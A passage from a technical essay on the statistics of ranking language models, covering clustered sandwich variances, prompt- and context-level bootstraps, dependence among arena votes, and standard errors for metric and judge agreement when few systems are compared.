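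The variance of the difference between two strengths is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. Step 2 has to come before step 3, because if the evaluator squares each residual before adding them up, V is close to H and the standard errors are close to the naive ones.

A bootstrap that resamples whole prompts and refits the ranking model each time gives an equivalent answer in large samples. Neither method is necessary for average win rates, because each model has one win rate per prompt and the standard errors can be clustered by prompt directly.

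*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the sandwich variance in a larger model that also estimates how each judge responds to quality, position, length and its own model family. The paper simulated eight models and five judges, and all five judged the same pair of responses on each prompt. Nominal 95% intervals covered the true win probabilities 82.8% to 84.1% of the time when the calculation treated judgments as independent, and 94.4% to 95.2% when it summed them by prompt. The dependence here came from several judges reading the same two responses, but summing by prompt also accounts for dependence from overlapping pairs.

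Clustering by prompt does not correct a statistical model that leaves out the judges' biases. In the same simulations, prompt-clustered intervals from a model without position, length and family effects had 55.3% coverage with 1,000 judgments and 36.3% with 10,000, because more data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values. On the benchmark MT-Bench, claude-v1 ranked first when the model left out the position effect, but GPT-4 ranked first when the model included it, in agreement with human votes.

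*RankJudge* (2026) also reports sandwich standard errors for a Bradley–Terry model, but clusters them by pair. In general, clustering by pair accounts for repeated verdicts on the same pair, but it is enough only if no response appears in two pairs and different pairs are otherwise independent.

### Four research proposals per context

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Proves You Wrong*, compared the two ways of resampling on real data. Their benchmark tests whether language models can propose research ideas that an experiment could refute. It has 200 contexts, each a set of four related machine-learning papers. Four models each wrote one proposal per context and stated the result that would prove it wrong, which gave 800 proposals and 1,200 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every pair in both orders and chose the same winner both times for 950 of them. The two judgments of a pair count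 as one observation, because counting them separately would double the apparent sample size.

One bootstrap resampled the 1,200 pairs, and the other resampled the 200 contexts, keeping each context's six pairs together. The table shows the widths of the resulting 95% intervals for the Bradley–Terry strengths. The average win rates are calculated from the published counts, with each of the 250 pairs without a stable winner counted as half a win for each model.

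| Model | Average win rate | Strength | Width, resampling pairs | Width, resampling contexts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 81.3% | 1.26 | 0.268 | 0.299 | 11.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.74 | 0.248 | 0.302 | 21.9% |
| GLM-5 | 31.3% | −0.73 | 0.245 | 0.311 | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 18.5% | −1.28 | 0.277 | 0.333 | 20.2% |

The ranking was the same in all 10,000 repetitions of both bootstraps. Intervals up to 27% wider do not change the order because neighbouring models differ in strength by at least 0.52, while the wider intervals imply a standard error of only about 0.08 for each strength.

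The treatment of the 250 unstable pairs could matter more. Wang and colleagues describe the strengths as estimates from the 950 stable pairs, but the published values reproduce the models' win totals only if the other 250 count as ties. If all 250 went to the lower-ranked model in each pair, the order by total wins would not change, but GPT-5.2's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 would shrink to 424 wins against 419. Claude would also win their direct comparison by 110 to 90, and DeepSeek-V3.2 would beat GLM-5 by 107 to 93. This assumption is deliberately extreme, and a second judge from another model family, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, also produced the original ranking.

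The observed increases of 11% to 27% are close to those expected from the variance ratio. If the four models were equally strong, the increase would be 29% with an error-free judge, and the observed increases would correspond to sharing correlations of about 0.12 to 0.31. These models are far from equally strong, so the correlations are only rough estimates.

The effect is small because each pair of proposals shares a proposal with only four other pairs, however many contexts the benchmark has. The benchmark's pairs come from 800 proposals in 200 separate groups. A round-robin of 50 responses to one prompt produces about as many pairs (1,225), but each shares a response with 96 others. If 20 models had written proposals for the same 200 contexts, the naive standard errors could have been less than half the true ones.

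### Live arenas

In a live arena, users submit their own prompts and vote on the responses. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* both define a Chatbot Arena battle as one user request, the responses of two anonymous systems and the user's vote. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), which compares agents that operate a computer, likewise starts two new runs for every task. Votes in different battles therefore normally concern different responses, so the independence assumption in the Bradley–Terry likelihood is much closer to the truth than in a round-robin.

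Dependence also remains between votes by the same user. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* uses 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes from 6,120 people, an average of 2.6 each. A person who likes long answers will tend to favour the same models in every battle. If everyone voted equally often and two votes by one person had a correlation of 0.05, the variance would be about 8% larger than under independence, but a few very active voters could raise it much more. Kovuru and Jannu account for this dependence with a sandwich variance that sums contributions by judge.

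Prompts can also recur, since many users try the same riddle or greeting. An evaluator who knows the user and prompt for each battle can compute V once with battles grouped by user and once with them grouped by prompt, add the two, and subtract the version that squares each battle separately, as in the dyadic-robust estimator.

Some battles receive several votes. Kovuru and Jannu assign three judges to a random fraction of battles to measure agreement. These judges see the same two runs, so their votes are not independent evidence about the agents. Han and Kim had five language models re-judge 4,000 battles. They used only the first vote from each conversation and resampled whole battles, keeping the human vote and all five models' verdicts together. Resampling whole battles suits the data because each response belongs to one battle, but it does not account for users who voted in several.

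### When the models are the sample

So far the models have been fixed, and the claims have been about the named models on a leaderboard. Some studies instead use a set of models to evaluate something else. For example, a study might measure how often an automatic metric puts two systems in the same order as human raters do. With 20 systems, this share is calculated over 190 pairs, but if the claim extends to other systems, the sample size is 20.

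This share measures agreement with a gold ordering, here the human ratings, so it is a one-sample U-statistic. Suppose the metric's scores and the human scores follow a bivariate normal distribution and agree on 80% of pairs. Then σ²₂ is 0.16 and σ²₁ is about 0.0102, and the single-pool formula gives

Var(U) = (1/190) · (2 × 18 × 0.0102 + 0.16) = 0.0028

The standard error is 5.3 percentage points, but treating the 190 pairs as independent would give 2.9. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of agreement.

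| Agreement on pairs of 20 systems | Naive standard error | Standard error for new systems |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 points | 8.1 points |
| 80% | 2.9 points | 5.3 points |
| 95% | 1.6 points | 2.0 points |

The gap narrows for an accurate metric because its few errors mostly involve pairs of nearly equal systems. These errors contribute to the interaction term rather than to the term for any one system. With real data, the evaluator computes the share of each system's pairs that the metric orders correctly, then applies the single-pool standard error formula to these shares. To compare two metrics on the same systems, the evaluator averages the difference between their kernel values over each system's pairs and applies the same formula to those averages.

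Machine translation researchers have for years compared metrics by the share of system pairs each metric orders correctly. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) calls this share *pairwise accuracy*. The paper's test sets contain 12 to 15 translation systems. The 2022 English-to-German set had 14 systems and 91 pairs, and the 21 metrics studied had only 11 distinct accuracies, from 0.626 to 0.813. Under the normal model, an accuracy of 80% on 14 systems has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

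Thompson and colleagues propose *soft pairwise accuracy*, which gives partial credit. For each pair of systems, they calculate a p-value for the hypothesis that the first is better, once from the human scores and once from the metric's. The kernel is one minus the absolute difference between the two p-values, so the score changes by less than a whole pair when two nearly equal systems swap order. The new measure was more stable when they removed systems, and it produced 31% more significant differences between metrics. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) lists both measures among those that have recently gained prominence.

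The extra significant differences are between the particular systems tested, because Thompson and colleagues test significance by permuting over inputs, which keeps the set of systems fixed. The 2024 test sets in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) also have far more inputs (722 to 998 text segments) than systems (21 to 26).

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) uses a different bootstrap for each kind of claim. Resampling the inputs gives a confidence interval for the same systems on new inputs. Resampling the systems gives one for new systems on the same inputs, and resampling both gives one for new systems on new inputs.

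More inputs hardly reduce the uncertainty from the choice of systems. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calculated the metrics on every test input instead of only those with human annotations. On two datasets, this made the confidence intervals 14% and 12% narrower when both systems and inputs were resampled, but 1% and 6% narrower when only systems were.

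**Judges and reward models.** Han and Kim compared each judge's ranking of nine systems with the human ranking. Kendall's tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67. With 36 pairs of systems, the difference between 0.67 and 0.89 is four pairs. They computed a 95% interval for the median, 0.56 to 0.72, by resampling battles with the nine systems fixed. For a claim about other systems, the normal model gives a standard error of 0.16 for a single judge with a tau of 0.67, so the interval would extend about 0.3 on either side. Han and Kim also simulated judges that made the same number of errors at random, and every observed tau fell within the simulated 95% range. Nine systems are too few to tell from the ranking alone whether a judge's disagreement with humans is systematic or random.

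*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports rank correlations over 20 language models. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one judging prompt, had a tau of 0.905, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 0.884. Gemini therefore ordered 181 of the 190 pairs correctly and Claude 179, which gives little reason to prefer either judge for ranking new models.

The study's main validation uses even fewer models. The researchers trained one language model with each of nine reward models, collected 12,190 human votes on the results, and found a correlation of 0.77 between benchmark scores and human preference. The votes make the nine preference scores precise, but the correlation has only nine data points. If the nine were a random sample from a bivariate normal population, the standard 95% interval would run from 0.22 to 0.95. Even this interval is probably optimistic, because the researchers compared many combinations of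 metrics and subject areas before identifying the best predictors.
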